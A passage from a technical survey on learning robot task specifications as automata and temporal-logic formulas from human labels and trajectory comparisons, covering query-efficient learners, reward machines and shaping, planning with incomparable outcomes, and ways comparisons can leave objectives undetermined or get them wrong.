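Shah and colleagues' learner can ask for either kind of answer. They cite studies in which people found comparisons easier than labels and made fewer mistakes with them, so their aim is to replace some labels with comparisons. The designer sets a cost for each. The learner keeps track of which tasks fit the answers so far, using a logic solver to find small automata that do. For each question, it then proceeds as follows:

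1. It picks a few of the remaining candidates (two, in their implementation) and some traces on which they disagree.
2. It finds the label question and the comparison that would leave the fewest of these candidates in the worst case.
3. It calculates a loss for each question, which is its cost divided by the cost of the more expensive kind, multiplied by the share of candidates that would remain.
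4. It chooses between them at random, favoring the question with the lower loss.

If a label costs four times as much as a comparison and would leave half the candidates, its loss is 0.5. A comparison that would leave three quarters of them has a loss of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, so it is the better choice. If the two cost the same, the losses would be 0.5 and 0.75, and the label would be better.

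The learner doesn't know the answers in advance, so it estimates the losses in two ways. One estimate assumes the worst case but ignores the possibility that the traces are incomparable. The other averages the losses from earlier questions of the same kind, so the estimated loss for comparisons rises if the person keeps declining to rank traces. A bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which of several options works best, chooses which estimate to follow.

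Shah and colleagues first tested their learner on a simulated robot that had to visit a drying tile between getting wet and recharging. The robot started with the rules that it had to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. L\* needed 11 labels and two equivalence queries. When labels were weighted four times as heavily as comparisons, Shah and colleagues' learner needed fewer labels and the same number of equivalence queries, but more questions overall. On average, it used about two extra comparisons for each label it avoided. In another test, on learning limits on a car's travel time and distance from other cars, it used about 2.4.

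Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. Shah and colleagues also tested the learner on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small automata. The table shows average results over 20 runs when a label is weighted eight times as heavily as a comparison. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the change in the weighted total of labels and comparisons when the learner can use comparisons. It leaves out equivalence queries, whose number was the same with and without comparisons.

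| Language | Labels, without comparisons | Labels, with comparisons | Comparisons | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | −3% |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | −36% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | −36% |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | +4% |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | −53% |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | −12% |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | +18% |

Comparisons reduced the number of labels every time, but they raised the total number of questions for the two languages that needed the most labels. Larger tasks can require many more comparisons. When the researchers extended language 4 from three states to six, the average number rose from 34 to 219. Comparisons might also save fewer labels with real people, because the researchers designed the simulated preferences for these languages to be informative.

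Unlike REMAP, this learner can cope with some wrong answers. If the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or prefers a trace they labelled unacceptable to one they labelled acceptable, the learner finds and drops the conflicting answers. It then has to ask more questions, and their number rises with the error rate. It doesn't detect wrong answers that conflict with nothing else.

### Can people answer equivalence queries?

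L\*, REMAP and the learner from Shah and colleagues all rely on equivalence queries. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) uses the traditional term "minimally adequate teacher" for one who can answer both membership and equivalence queries, but this is hard for a person to do. Siu and colleagues' participants tended to approve faulty specifications, and an equivalence query is harder still, because someone who rejects the automaton must also find a trace that it gets wrong. In Shah and colleagues' largest test, a counting task with 40 states, the learner made an average of about 23 equivalence queries.

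The usual substitute, which Angluin discusses in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), is to test the automaton on random traces. If the teacher finds no mistake, the learner accepts it. Hsiung and colleagues calculate how many tests REMAP needs to have at least a 1 − d chance of ending with an automaton that is wrong on at most a share ε of traces drawn the same way. For the kth equivalence query, the number is

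(1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2).

If ε and d are both 5%, the first three equivalence queries take up to 74, 88 and 102 tests. A run with three queries therefore takes up to 264 tests, compared with 23 traces in the final bell table. A wrong automaton may fail early and save some tests, but the last automaton has to pass all 102 of its tests.

Each test also requires the correct value of a trace, so a sampled equivalence query requires a batch of labels. Hsiung and colleagues ran this version of REMAP 100 times on each task. As the number of tests grew, the share of learned machines that were correct approached 100%, and agents trained on the learned machines did as well as those trained on the true ones. But with a human teacher, the tests would require most of the labelling that comparisons were supposed to replace.

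### Labels and distinguishing traces

Roy and Huang avoid equivalence queries by considering only LTLf formulas up to a size fixed in advance. Their learner lists all of these formulas and keeps those that agree with the labels so far, a set called the version space. It takes the smallest formula in this set as its current hypothesis and compares it with the others one at a time.

For each rival formula, the program looks for a distinguishing trace, one that only one of the two formulas accepts. Suppose the hypothesis for the bell task is "(a and next a) or (b and next b)", which checks only the first visit, and the rival is the correct formula. The hypothesis accepts the trace "a, a, b" and the rival doesn't. The person labels the trace unacceptable, which rules out the hypothesis and every other formula that accepts it. If no distinguishing trace exists, the two formulas mean the same thing,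 and the program discards the rival without asking the person anything.

When no rivals are left, the hypothesis must be right, provided that the original list included the correct formula. The program can therefore check the hypothesis without an equivalence query, but only if someone has chosen a size limit large enough to include the correct formula. In the main experiments, the limit was one more than the size of the correct formula, which a real user wouldn't know.

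The tests used 36 target formulas and a simulated teacher. For 20 of the formulas, the learner could ask about any trace. The other 16 were tasks in four simulated environments, including an office and a taxi world, and the learner could ask only about traces possible in those environments. Each run began with the labels of ten random traces. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a correct formula in all 180 runs. On average, it needed 6.2 more labels when it could ask about any trace and 2.5 more in the environments.

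The 2.5 is the average total of 12.5 labels minus the ten initial traces. But some runs in the environments used only five labels in total, perhaps because some of their initial traces were identical. If so, the average number of further questions was higher than 2.5. The environments also make the problem easier. In the taxi world, a delivery is impossible without a pickup, so the learner doesn't have to distinguish "eventually deliver" from "eventually pick up and then deliver". The formula it returns might not express the same task in another environment.

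Comparing the hypothesis with only the top three rivals saved a few questions but often stopped too early. The learner succeeded in 64 to 100 of the 100 runs on free traces and 40 to 64 of the 80 runs in the environments, depending on how it ordered the rivals. Roy and Huang then checked whether random testing would catch the failures. On free traces, 60 tests caught all 44 failures. In the environments, 60 tests caught only 3 of 135, and 300 tests caught 21. The undetected formulas disagreed with the correct one on at most about 0.2% of random runs, so random testing can be a poor substitute for an equivalence query when the mistakes involve rare behaviour.

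The learner can also ask for hints in plain language. It might ask whether something required is missing or whether events happen in the wrong order, and then ask for the requirement itself. In a pickup-and-delivery example, one hint reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16. When the learner used hints about the type of problem to narrow the search, correct hints reduced the average number of labels by 10% on free traces and 16% in the environments, but incorrect hints reduced successful runs from 100 to 74 on free traces and from 80 to 43 in the environments. When the learner used the hints only to decide which rivals to consider first, incorrect hints did not cause this drop, but correct hints barely reduced the number of labels.

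Searching formulas suits some tasks much better than others. The largest targets had seven parts, counting each event and operator as one part, and the learner generated up to 5.1 million formulas to find them. Raising the size limit from eight to nine produced 31.4 million formulas in one run, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The bell formula has 13 parts when "always eventually a" expresses that the last letter is a. Unless a much shorter version exists, it is far too large for this learner to find, although L\* finds the five-state automaton after labelling 23 traces. Searching formulas can work better for tasks with many events. If any combination of events can occur at once, each additional event doubles the number of letters, and L\* has to fill in a transition from every state for every letter.

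Roy and Huang's simulated teacher never mislabelled a trace. One wrong label would permanently remove the correct formula from the version space. Greenman and colleagues' students made mistakes about 3% of the time when they checked traces. At a 3% error rate, a run with 16 labels has about a 39% chance of including at least one mistake, if mistakes are independent. Roy and Huang plan to study noisy labels and human users in future work.

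## How is a learned temporal objective turned into behaviour?

Even with an automaton that ranks every trace correctly, a robot needs a policy to choose its actions, such as which room to enter from a corridor. The usual way to find one is to run the automaton alongside the robot and choose each action based on both the robot's location and the automaton's state.

### The bell task on product states

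The environment has six states and the bell automaton has five, which makes 30 possible pairs. Whenever the robot moves, the automaton reads the label of the new location and moves too. (The corridor has no label, so the automaton stays where it is.) As Rahmani and colleagues define the product, the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is T(s, a, s′) if the label of s′ takes the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise. Most of the 30 pairs therefore never occur. If the run ends when the robot first reaches the room that called, only nine do:

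| Location | Automaton states that can occur there | Product states |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Idle | 1 |
| Bell from A | Called from A, not there | 1 |
| Bell from B | Called from B, not there | 1 |
| Corridor | Called from A, not there; called from B, not there | 2 |
| Room A | Called from A, there; called from B, not there | 2 |
| Room B | Called from A, not there; called from B, there | 2 |

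The reward is 1 for arriving in the room that called and 0 for everything else. This is a per-step reward on product states, so ordinary reinforcement learning works without changes. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the return from taking action a in product state x and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate toward

reward + γ × (the highest Q at the next product state).

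With γ at 0.9, the estimates for "corridor, called from A" settle at 1 for entering room A and 0.81 for entering room B, because a robot in the wrong room needs two more steps to correct its mistake. After a call from B, the values are swapped.

Ending the run on arrival matters. If the robot could leave the right room and continue, the corridor would also be paired with each of the two "there" states, making 11 product states, and a robot that received a reward of 1 for every arrival would walk in and out forever. If the task must allow detours after a success, the designer can add a "stop" action in each room and give the reward only for stopping in the right one.

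*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) still uses this construction, treating a temporal-logic task as a decision process on product states with a reward for each state and action.

The robot has to track the automaton's state while it works, so it needs the labelling function after training as well. If the robot mistakes B's bell for A's, even a perfect policy will take it to the wrong room. Most methods assume somebody supplies correct labels. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues) instead learns the labelling function from 350 labelled trajectories of a simulated robot arm.

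### Sparse rewards and denser feedback

A robot rewarded only for success has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by chance. In the bell task, choosing a room at random succeeds half the time. But if a task has five steps and random exploration has a 10% chance of completing each, only one run in 100,000 earns a reward.

A reward machine doesn't necessarily reward an agent before it finishes the task. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then take the ore to market. The machine gives no reward for finding the equipment or the ore, and a reward of 1 or 1.1 at the market.

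Knowing the reward machine lets a program learn more from each step. QRM, a version of Q-learning for reward machines, updates the estimates for every machine state after each move. Suppose the robot enters room A after a call from A. The program can tell from the machine that the same move would have earned nothing after a call from B, so it updates both corridor states. Ordinary Q-learning on the product could have made each of these updates.

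Another remedy is to reward progress without changing which policy is best. Potential-based shaping gives each product state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. In the bell task, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the room that called, so it is −1 in the corridor, −2 in the wrong room and 0 in the right one. With γ at 0.9, entering the right room earns an extra 1, entering the wrong one costs 0.8, and returning to the corridor earns 1.1. A robot that makes the detour gains

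−0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1

in total, exactly what the direct route gains. The potentials cancel along any route between the same two states, so a loop can't produce a profit.

Li and colleagues point out that a potential based only on the machine's state gives no signal until that state changes, which may never happen if the robot must first pick up a block. They estimate from recorded data how close the robot is to making each basic statement true or false, then combine these estimates for the task at hand. Their agents learned behaviours that never appeared in the 350 recorded trajectories, while approaches that didn't combine statements in this way failed.

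The formula can also supply graded feedback directly. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a version of LTLf in which every statement has a value between 0 and 1. As with STL robustness, "and" takes the minimum and "eventually" takes the maximum, but "not" subtracts the value from 1. The monitor is an automaton with registers that store the running minimums and maximums, and it outputs the formula's current value as a reward at every step. If the robot's closeness to room A is 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and then 1, the monitor for "eventually in room A" outputs 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, while a true-or-false monitor outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1.

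They compared these monitors with true-or-false ones and with hand-designed rewards in 12 simulated environments. The agents never saw the measure of success, which was a task-completion score calculated at the end of each run. Five of the results, in percent, were:

| Environment | Hand-designed reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
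| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Sokoban (push boxes) | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false one in every environment except Frozen Lake, although some margins were under one point. The hand-designed reward beat the graded monitor in nine of the 12 environments, so using a formula saves design work but often lowers performance.

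Graded rewards also bring back old problems. A robot that hovers near the goal for 20 steps at a reward of 0.9 per step collects 18 before discounting, while one that finishes immediately and ends the run collects 1. The registers are also a form of memory. Two runs can reach the same place with different maximums, so the state must include the registers for the reward to depend on the current state alone. The product that Adalat and Belardinelli define does not include them.

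STL robustness can serve the same purpose on real-valued signals. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) converts it into dense rewards for a four-legged robot.

### RLAF: an automaton in place of the human judge

Alinejad and colleagues use an automaton, rather than a person, to compare trajectories and then learn a reward from the comparisons. Their method therefore tests whether comparisons can train a policy for a temporal task, but not whether they can reveal what someone wants.

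The main scoring rule is

score = w_s × (subgoals completed in order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal),

with w_s much larger than w_d. In one of their games, an agent must get a key, a sword from a locked chest and a shield before it can defeat a dragon. With weights of 100 and 1, a run that gets the key and ends three squares from the next subgoal scores 97. One that gets the key but ends six squares away scores 94, and one that ends a square short of the key scores −1. The program keeps only the order of the scores.

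It then fits a reward r((s, q), a) on product states. For each pair, the loss is

max(0, m − (return of the better run − return of the worse run)),

where m is a margin set in advance. If m is 1 and the returns are 2 and 1.4, the loss is 0.4. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. The Bradley–Terry penalty, by contrast, always falls a little more as the gap widens.

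There are two ways to train the policy. The static variant collects runs from a random policy, learns the reward once, then optimizes the policy. The dynamic variant repeats the cycle, comparing runs from the latest policy and updating the reward each time. Random runs seldom get far into a long task, so the static variant may get few comparisons involving later subgoals.

Alinejad and colleagues prove that the learned policy is close to the best possible under four assumptions:

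- Whenever the automaton prefers one trajectory, its true return is higher by at least some fixed amount.
- Some reward on product states can reproduce the true ordering of the relevant trajectories.
- Training succeeds, in the sense that learned returns are within ε_r of the true ones for most trajectories, with probability at least 1 − ζ.
- Q-learning tries every action in every product state infinitely often.

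With probability at least 1 − ζ, the policy's expected true return is then within ε_r + ε_t of the maximum. The ε_t term covers any remaining mismatch, such as unusual trajectories on which the learned return is wrong. The theorem applies only to finite environments, so it doesn't cover their experiments in continuous ones.

The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which rankings can't guarantee. Suppose three runs have true returns of 0, 1 and 10, and the program learns values of 0, 3 and 4. With a margin of 1, every loss is zero. Suppose the robot must then choose between the middle run for certain and an even chance of the worst or the best. The gamble has a true expected return of 5, compared with 1 for the middle run, but the learned values are 2 for the gamble and 3 for the middle run, so the robot wrongly chooses the middle run. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person's occasional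 inconsistency would give some indication of the size of each gap, but an automaton always ranks the same pair the same way.

The experiments covered four grid worlds, a hilly track where the agent must manage its energy, and a simulated warehouse with 12 state variables. The baselines were a hand-designed reward, two methods that attach fixed rewards to automaton transitions, and one that shapes rewards using a temporal-logic formula. Alinejad and colleagues report most results as learning curves. The dynamic variant earned the most reward per training step in two of the grid worlds, and both variants were competitive in the other two. Both variants beat every baseline on the track and in the warehouse.

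These comparisons probably overstate RLAF's advantage. Its scoring rule includes the distance to the next subgoal, which the automaton baselines don't receive, so some of the advantage may come from that extra information. The reward-machine baseline earns 1 for each correct transition in the main text, but in the appendix it earns 5, plus 10 at the end. The temporal-logic baseline's potential should rise as the agent gets closer to success, but the printed formula makes it fall. If the code follows the formula, shaping would have discouraged progress and slowed that baseline down.

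RLAF can also score a run by adding up the values of its automaton transitions, which are learned in a simpler version of the environment. In the dragon game, agents that continued from the end of a run succeeded 94% of the time if the run's score was above the median, and 73% of the time otherwise. Students that used these values learned faster in larger grids. However, the values come from a teacher trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with numerical rewards, which RLAF otherwise avoids.

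### Planning when some goals are incomparable

A single reward can't represent the bee robot's task, because its supervisor doesn't rank the mixed outcome against pollinating only tulips. No policy guarantees the best outcome, because rain stops the robot from pollinating, a bird can force it to hide, and its battery lasts 12 steps. The planner therefore has to compare probability distributions over outcomes.

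Suppose a bold policy has a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst. A safe policy has a 10% chance of each of these and a 40% chance of each middle outcome. Rahmani and colleagues consider three rules for comparing policies, called the weak, strong and weak* orders. Each rule looks at the chance of ending in certain sets of outcomes:

| Set of outcomes | Bold | Safe | Weak | Strong | Weak* |
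|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 50% | 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Best or mixed | 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best or tulips only | 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anything but the worst | 50% | 90% | No | Yes | Yes |

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every set the rule uses and better on at least one. The bold policy dominates under the weak order, the safe policy dominates under the weak* order, and neither dominates under the strong order. All three rules are consistent with the supervisor's ranking of the outcomes, so the ranking doesn't determine which rule to use.

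Once someone has chosen a rule, planning is a multi-objective problem. The program builds the product of the environment and the preference automaton, and treats each set in the rule as a goal whose probability it tries to maximize. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy improves one of these probabilities without reducing another. Rahmani and colleagues prove that no policy dominates a Pareto-optimal one under the chosen rule, so any standard multi-objective solver can be used.

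There may be many Pareto-optimal policies, and computing all of them is generally infeasible. One way to pick a policy is to maximize a weighted sum of the objectives. If the weights are positive, the resulting policy is never dominated, but choosing the weights means making a trade-off that the supervisor declined to make.

### Passing a weighted formula to an optimizer

For weighted STL, a program can search for the trajectory directly. Rahmani and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that does this with mixed-integer linear programming, the technique that Karagulle and colleagues used to learn the weights from known runs. In planning, the weights are already known, and the program solves for the robot's positions and movements at each time step.

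Known weights make planning simpler in one respect, because a weighted margin is linear in the robot's position if the margin itself is. For an "and", the optimization program introduces a score variable that can't exceed any of the weighted margins, and maximizes it. For an "or" or an "eventually", it adds variables that must be 0 or 1 to choose which alternative counts. Further constraints describe how the robot can move.

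In the hospital robot example, the optimizer can find a path that scores higher than either run the staff compared. With weights of 1 on clearance and 0.04 on time, the careful run scored 0.08 and the quick run 0.1. Suppose the robot can also follow any path between them, trading clearance for time at a constant rate. The best path then scores about 0.245, staying roughly 0.75 metres from the walls and taking about 24 seconds. Staff compared only the two original runs, so this path's high score depends on how the formula models their trade-off between clearance and time.

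Rahmani and colleagues note that planners for deterministic systems don't carry over to uncertain ones, where even a fixed policy produces a distribution over outcomes.

### How fast can a policy improve from comparisons?

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, give guarantees for learning a policy directly from comparisons of whole trajectories, without requiring a per-step reward. In each of T rounds, the program runs two policies and learns which of the two resulting trajectories the person prefers. Its regret is the amount by which the average score of the two policies falls short of the best policy's score, added up over all the rounds. (This differs from the regret in Knox and colleagues' model, which measures the quality of individual decisions.)

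They assume that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. Each feature may depend on the whole trajectory. For the bell task, the features could be whether the robot ended in the room that called and how many separate visits it made to that room. If room a called and the weights are 3 and −0.5, the traces "a, a", "a, b, a" and "a, b" score 2.5, 2 and −0.5. They also assume that the judgments follow the Bradley–Terry model, that every run has the same number of steps, and that the features and weights stay within known limits.

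The algorithm estimates the weights from the judgments so far and discards any policy that is clearly worse than another. From the rest, it picks the two whose difference in expected features is the most uncertain, so that comparing them gives as much information as possible.

If the program is given a model of how the environment behaves, its regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to d√T, ignoring logarithms. The average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce it to about a tenth. If the program has to learn how the environment behaves, the bound also depends on the number of states and actions and the length of the runs. The abstract and the theorem give different formulas for this case, but the bound grows with √T in both.

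The guarantee covers history-dependent tasks, but the designer has to supply features that capture the history. The feature "ended in the room that called" already encodes most of the bell task. A designer who doesn't know which events matter could use a separate feature for each of the 2,048 traces with a call and ten visits. The theorem would still apply, but d would be 2,048 instead of 2, which would make the bound about a thousand times larger. Learning an automaton first could provide a short list of features, such as which state the trace ends in, but the guarantee wouldn't cover mistakes in the automaton.

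The theorem also covers only the number of comparisons, not the computing time. The algorithm searches over policies that can depend on the whole history. If a robot chooses between two rooms ten times in a row, there are 2,046 possible histories at which it may have to choose, and so more than 10⁶⁰⁰ deterministic policies to search.

### Why endless runs are harder

Guarantees like this one depend on runs that end. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) studies tasks written as LTL formulas in an unknown environment. It proves that a program can learn a near-optimal policy with high probability from a limited number of samples if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds.

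For example, suppose a robot's task is "eventually take a lift", and it must choose between two lobbies whose doors lock behind it. In one, a lift arrives each minute with probability p, and in the other no lift ever comes. On an endless run, the robot is certain to succeed if it chooses the lobby with the lift and certain to fail otherwise. If the program can practise for N minutes, the chance that a lift arrives during practice is at most Np. However large N is, p may be so small that almost certainly no lift arrives and the program has to guess.

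A deadline removes the problem. If the robot has 60 minutes, its chance of success is at most 60p, even in the right lobby. When p is tiny, guessing loses almost nothing because both lobbies are almost equally bad. To keep the loss below 5%, the program only has to detect values of p above 1 in 1,200. At that rate, about 3,600 minutes in the right lobby give it a 95% chance of seeing a lift.

Using LTLf instead of LTL doesn't have quite the same effect, because an LTLf trace is finite but can be arbitrarily long. "Eventually take a lift" is therefore still out of reach unless something limits the length of the run. Rahmani and colleagues allow runs of any finite length, but they give their planner the environment's probabilities, so it doesn't have to learn them.

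Discounting works like a soft deadline. With γ at 0.99, a reward 459 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value, so very rare events hardly matter. But discounting also changes the task. A 60% chance of success at step 10 has a discounted value of 0.54, while certain success at step 100 has a value of 0.37. A robot that maximizes discounted value therefore takes the 60% chance, although the certain route is better if the task is only to succeed eventually. The 2021 paper sorts earlier methods into those that switch to an easier objective and those that accept a weaker guarantee.

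### Temporal rules for agents built on language models

Recent work combining temporal logic with language models tends to start from a given rule instead of learning one from people's judgments. *Logic-VLA* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, to follow a given STL formula. The model first learns to imitate trajectories that satisfy the formula. It then trains on pairs of comparable runs, one that satisfies the formula and one that violates it, and learns to favor the run that satisfies it. The preferences therefore come from the formula, much as they come from the automaton in RLAF.

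Logic-VLA also has to connect a judgment about a whole run to the short bursts of movement the model produces. Its training method samples several time windows from each run and combines the model's scores across them, because no single burst can satisfy or violate the formula.

In other systems, a language model writes the rules. *LogicGuard* (2025) uses a language model to generate LTL constraints for agents in simulated environments, to keep them safe and improve their performance on long tasks. In the four-legged robot project, language models propose STL formulas with adjustable thresholds. The program then sets the thresholds using expert trajectories and discards any formula that doesn't fit the trajectories.

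An engineer could in principle replace the written rule in Logic-VLA with a formula learned from comparisons, since the training pairs require only a way to tell runs that satisfy the rule from runs that violate it. The policy would then learn any mistakes in the formula along with the task.

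## What can comparisons leave undetermined or get wrong?

A learned objective can fit every comparison and still lead a robot to do the wrong thing. More comparisons of the same kind don't always help, because people may have been unable to express what matters, or the learner may be unable to represent it.

### Choices that involve chance

Suppose a hospital robot can reach the room that called by ramp or by lift. The ramp always takes thirty seconds. The lift takes ten seconds half the time, and otherwise it gets stuck and the robot never arrives. Two people agree that ten seconds is best and never arriving is worst, but they value the middle outcome differently:

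| | Ten seconds | Thirty seconds | Never arrives | Expected value of the lift | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | Ramp |
| Second person | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | Lift |

Both people give the same answers when comparing two finished runs, so those answers don't determine which route the robot should take. This problem arises only when runs can have at least three ranks, because if runs only succeed or fail, the robot should maximize its chance of success.

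*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what can be learned about a per-step reward from unlimited data of different kinds. Most kinds are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when chance is involved, because they show only how trajectories rank, not how much better one is than another.

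How often people make mistakes can supply the missing information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a person picks one run over another with probability p, the gap between their scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose someone prefers arriving in ten seconds to arriving in thirty 60% of the time, and arriving in thirty seconds to never arriving 90% of the time. The gaps are 0.41 and 2.20, so arriving in thirty seconds scores 84% of the way from worst to best, and the robot should take the ramp. If the two percentages were swapped, it would score only 16% of the way up, and the robot should take the lift.

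This calculation assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap in scores and follows the logistic curve exactly. It also assumes that the scores that determine how often people make mistakes are the ones they would use to choose between gambles. If a person instead presses the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the runs, and each pair is compared equally often, the model places the middle outcome exactly halfway between the other two, regardless of what the person thinks of the lift. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

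A better remedy is to ask about gambles directly, such as whether the person would rather the robot took the ramp or a lift that works half the time. If they choose the ramp, the next question can offer a lift that works 75% of the time, and so on. Seven consistent answers locate the middle outcome to within 1% of the scale. Skalse and colleagues prove that a full set of preferences between gambles determines a per-step reward up to changes that leave the optimal policy the same, but the rewards for steps that were impossible in the original environment remain arbitrary. If a door was always locked in one hospital, the comparisons don't constrain the reward for going through it in another.

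### Segments that leave out the call

For a per-step reward, short segments can be more informative than whole runs. Skalse and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry comparisons of segments of any length determine the reward for every possible step, partly because people can compare single steps in isolation. But in a temporal task, a short segment may contain none of the relevant history.

Suppose the bell rings at step 60 of a 200-step run and the robot enters a room at step 100. A segment must be at least 41 steps long to include both events, so no 25-step segment can show whether the robot went to the right room. Longer segments don't help much if a program cuts them at random, because only 10 of the 151 possible 50-step segments include both events. If the program cuts both runs this way, both segments will include the bell and the room entry in about one pair in 230.

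People may still choose between segments that don't show the call. If they know that calls come from room A more often, they may prefer the segment that ends in room A, and the learner will incorrectly treat this guess as a preference about rooms.

The simplest remedy is to show complete runs. For long runs, the program can cut uneventful stretches or add a caption such as "the bell rang in room A 40 steps ago". The learner needs the same information as the person. If only the person sees the caption, the learner may get opposite answers for identical clips.

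### Events without a label

A caption can mention an event only if the labelling function detects it. Suppose staff also want the robot to knock before it enters, but the labels record only a and b. Two runs have the trace "a, a", but the robot knocks in only one of them, and staff prefer that run. Because the traces are identical, no automaton over these two letters fits their answer.

The gap is harder to notice when the missing event coincides with a recorded one. If the robot happens to knock only at room A, an automaton can fit the comparisons by ranking successful visits to A above successful visits to B. The data don't contradict this ranking, even though staff don't care more about room A.

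Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the effect of missing information on a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. When the reward model had all the relevant information, the trained robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the model couldn't observe the food, success fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward also couldn't observe the food, but it succeeded 99.0% of the time. The missing information therefore prevented the reward model from learning the reward, even though the robot didn't need that information to do the task.

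If the missing fact leaves evidence, a program can estimate it. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study learners that calculate the probability of each hidden state from everything observed so far and base the reward on those probabilities. In the corridor, such a learner might assign a 90% probability to a call from A. More comparisons shrink one part of their error bound, but not the part that comes from mistakes in the learned model of the environment.

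The bound also requires old information to fade, so that early errors don't build up. If some hidden states never produce the same observations, the proof requires the possible next states from any two hidden states to overlap by more than 75%. The bell task violates this condition because a robot that has heard A's bell must never end up in the same hidden state as one that has heard B's. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the bell task, though the method might still work on it.

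An engineer can look for missing events by showing people pairs of runs that have the same trace. If the labels are sufficient, people should consider the runs equally good. If they consistently prefer one, the engineer can ask why and add a label.

Adding an explicit feature can help even when the learner already has the data needed to compute it. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. A scratch requires gentle contact with the itch at a point far enough from the previous contact. The reward model received all the necessary measurements, including those from the previous step, but the robot didn't learn to scratch even with more data and larger networks. It performed far better when the researchers added a feature that indicated whether a scratch had just occurred.

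### Wrong answers

Rahmani and Fu look for an automaton that agrees with every comparison, so a single mistake can mean that none exists. Suppose a person says that "a, a" and "b, b" are tied and that "b, b" and "a, b, a" are tied, then mistakenly says that "a, a" is better than "a, b, a". The first two answers imply a tie between "a, a" and "a, b, a", so no automaton fits all three.

Without the tie between "b, b" and "a, b, a", the same mistake can add states to the learned automaton without causing a contradiction. The true automaton is in the same state after "a" and after "a, b", because in both cases A has called and the robot isn't there. Adding another a to each gives "a, a" and "a, b, a", which the person has mistakenly ranked differently. Rahmani and Fu prove that one such answer stops their algorithm from merging the two states. The learned automaton then has separate states for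 whether the robot made a detour, which is irrelevant to the task.

The smallest data sets are the most vulnerable to mistaken answers. Sixteen comparisons were enough to relate the 17 traces for the bell task. If a person is right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance of 16 correct answers is only 44%. Any mistakes would go unnoticed, because 16 comparisons that connect 17 traces contain no loops and so can't contradict one another. Redundant comparisons make it possible to detect errors.

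Noise-tolerant methods allow the learned rule to disagree with some answers. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, do this for LTLf formulas learned from traces labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Their main algorithm turns the search into a maximum satisfiability problem, which has two kinds of constraint:

- Hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy. They ensure that the solution is a valid formula of a given size and that the program evaluates it correctly on each trace.
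- Soft constraints, which the solver can violate at a cost. There is one for each label, and the solver satisfies as many as possible, or the largest total weight if some labels matter more.

The algorithm starts with formulas of size one and increases the size until it finds a formula whose share of misclassified traces is within a chosen limit. With 100 traces and a limit of 5%, it returns a smallest formula that misclassifies at most five. A formula that classifies every trace correctly always exists, but it may just list the differences between individual traces, including those with wrong labels. Gaglione and colleagues' two algorithms ran faster and produced smaller formulas than earlier algorithms that fit every label, especially on noisy data.

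Comparisons can serve as soft constraints too. Karagulle and colleagues' solver for weighted STL already maximizes the number of correctly ordered pairs. A learner of preference automata could treat each human judgment as a soft constraint and keep the rules of a valid automaton as hard constraints.

The limit on errors should be set carefully, because the learner may dismiss correct judgments about rare runs as errors. Suppose 97 of 100 judgments concern direct bell runs and three concern detours. With a limit of 5%, the learner can dismiss all three detour judgments and return the automaton that counts b's. Giving unusual runs more weight or asking about them more than once would help. If a person is right 95% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right about 99.3% of the time, but repetition doesn't correct a mistake the person makes every time.

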